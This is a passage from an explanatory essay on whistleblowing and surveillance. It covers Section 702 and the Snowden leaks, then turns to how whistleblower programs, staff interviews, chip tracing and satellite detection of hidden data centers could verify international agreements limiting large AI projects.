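Section 702 is also the legal basis for many of the programs Snowden exposed, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). The government reported about 89,000 foreign targets in 2013. According to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), it now collects the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year and says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results.

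The NSA's phone records program ended partly because Snowden leaked a document that let opponents sue. *USA Today* had reported in 2006 that the agency was collecting call records, but the collection continued. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the people suing could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Four months later Snowden leaked a court order for the records of Verizon's customers. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could sue. An appeals court ruled the collection illegal in May 2015, and Congress ended it the next month.

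The phone records program was also the easiest to give up. A federal oversight board had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Officials have fought much harder to keep Section 702, and they have mostly succeeded.

Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026 after a long dispute over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. But a court had already approved collection until March 17, 2027, and KIOS reports that companies refusing to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

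If officials considered a secret AI program vital to national security, they would probably defend it as they have defended Section 702. A leak would then be more likely to give the program a legal basis and some supervision than to shut it down. Supervision could help if the main danger was carelessness, because outsiders could insist on safety tests, but it would do little to satisfy a leaker who thought nobody should build the system at all.

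### Whistleblowers in international AI agreements

Exposure would matter more if governments had already agreed on which projects to forbid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how countries could check one another's compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three rely on hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence gathering.

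A whistleblower under such an agreement would report privately to inspectors without handing over models or code. A government might therefore accept the program as legitimate and even help run it, whereas managers could only resist the 2013 pledge.

Some governments would still try to silence their citizens. In their appendix on whistleblower programs, Baker and colleagues propose that countries regularly send relevant employees to meet inspectors in a secure building. Because everyone would go, and for the same length of time, a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. Inspectors could also let employees check the parts of their employer's official declarations that concern their own work. An engineer who knew of no violation might still notice that the employer had described a training run falsely.

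Baker and colleagues also suggest encouraging reports with money, asylum and a workplace culture that approves of reporting. Scher's model for the payments is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected because of their information and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards for exposing a government would probably need another source of money, though, because a government caught cheating is unlikely to pay a fine. Rewards could also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after independent confirmation. Scher would extend asylum to a whistleblower's family, which would matter a great deal if the government could punish relatives left behind.

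Interviews could reveal violations even if nobody volunteered information, because a group of people who have agreed to lie may contradict one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but an official in the room might frighten the researcher into silence.

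Leaders could also tell their staff to report violations, including any ordered by a superior. As a precedent, Scher cites a 1973 directive in which James Schlesinger, then the CIA's director, told employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Their answers filled about 700 pages. A newspaper story the next year about some of the same activities led to congressional investigations and, in 1978, to FISA.

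The witness formula above suggests how much these measures could achieve. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical reports on three AI models. The table shows the chance that at least one person on a secret project would report a violation, for teams of those sizes and for a much smaller one.

| Team | People | If 1 in 1,000 would report | If 1 in 100 would report |
|---|---|---|---|
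| Small covert project | 50 | 5% | 39% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 25% | 94% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | 41% | 99.5% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | 71% | Nearly 100% |

If rewards and protection made people ten times as willing to report, a government would have little chance of hiding a project the size of GPT-4. The counts also leave out many possible witnesses, such as people who build and maintain data centers. But nobody knows whether incentives would have such a large effect, and a government that wanted to cheat would choose loyal people and tell each of them little. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear for these reasons.

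A ban would also discourage people from joining a covert project. Scher informally guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.

Physical evidence can make up for some of the uncertainty about whether insiders would leak. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden data center must be for inspectors to miss it. Satellites can reliably find one that uses at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because of its large cooling equipment. A data center with 1,000 chips has cooling units that look like those on a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-meter container. These limits come from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out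 a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government deliberately hid it.

Sales records can show that chips are missing without showing where they are. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest.

A whistleblower could tell inspectors which of thousands of ordinary buildings to search, and the chips they found there would prove the report true. Hardware checks also create more potential whistleblowers because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a government would need people to tamper with chips, alter designs or falsify records to get around the checks. Inspectors would need the right to act on a whistleblower's report, and governments would have to be willing to use that right. The Chemical Weapons Convention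 allows inspections of any facility at short notice, but Scher notes that no country has yet used this right.

Both kinds of evidence become weaker as projects get smaller, because a small site has less visible equipment and employs fewer people. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying limits on research. He cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. However, researchers often need many more chips to find out whether an idea works at full scale.

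Automation would leave even fewer people to report a covert project. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations and refuse to help with them. A government could have that training removed, but it would need people to remove it, and any of them could tell the inspectors.
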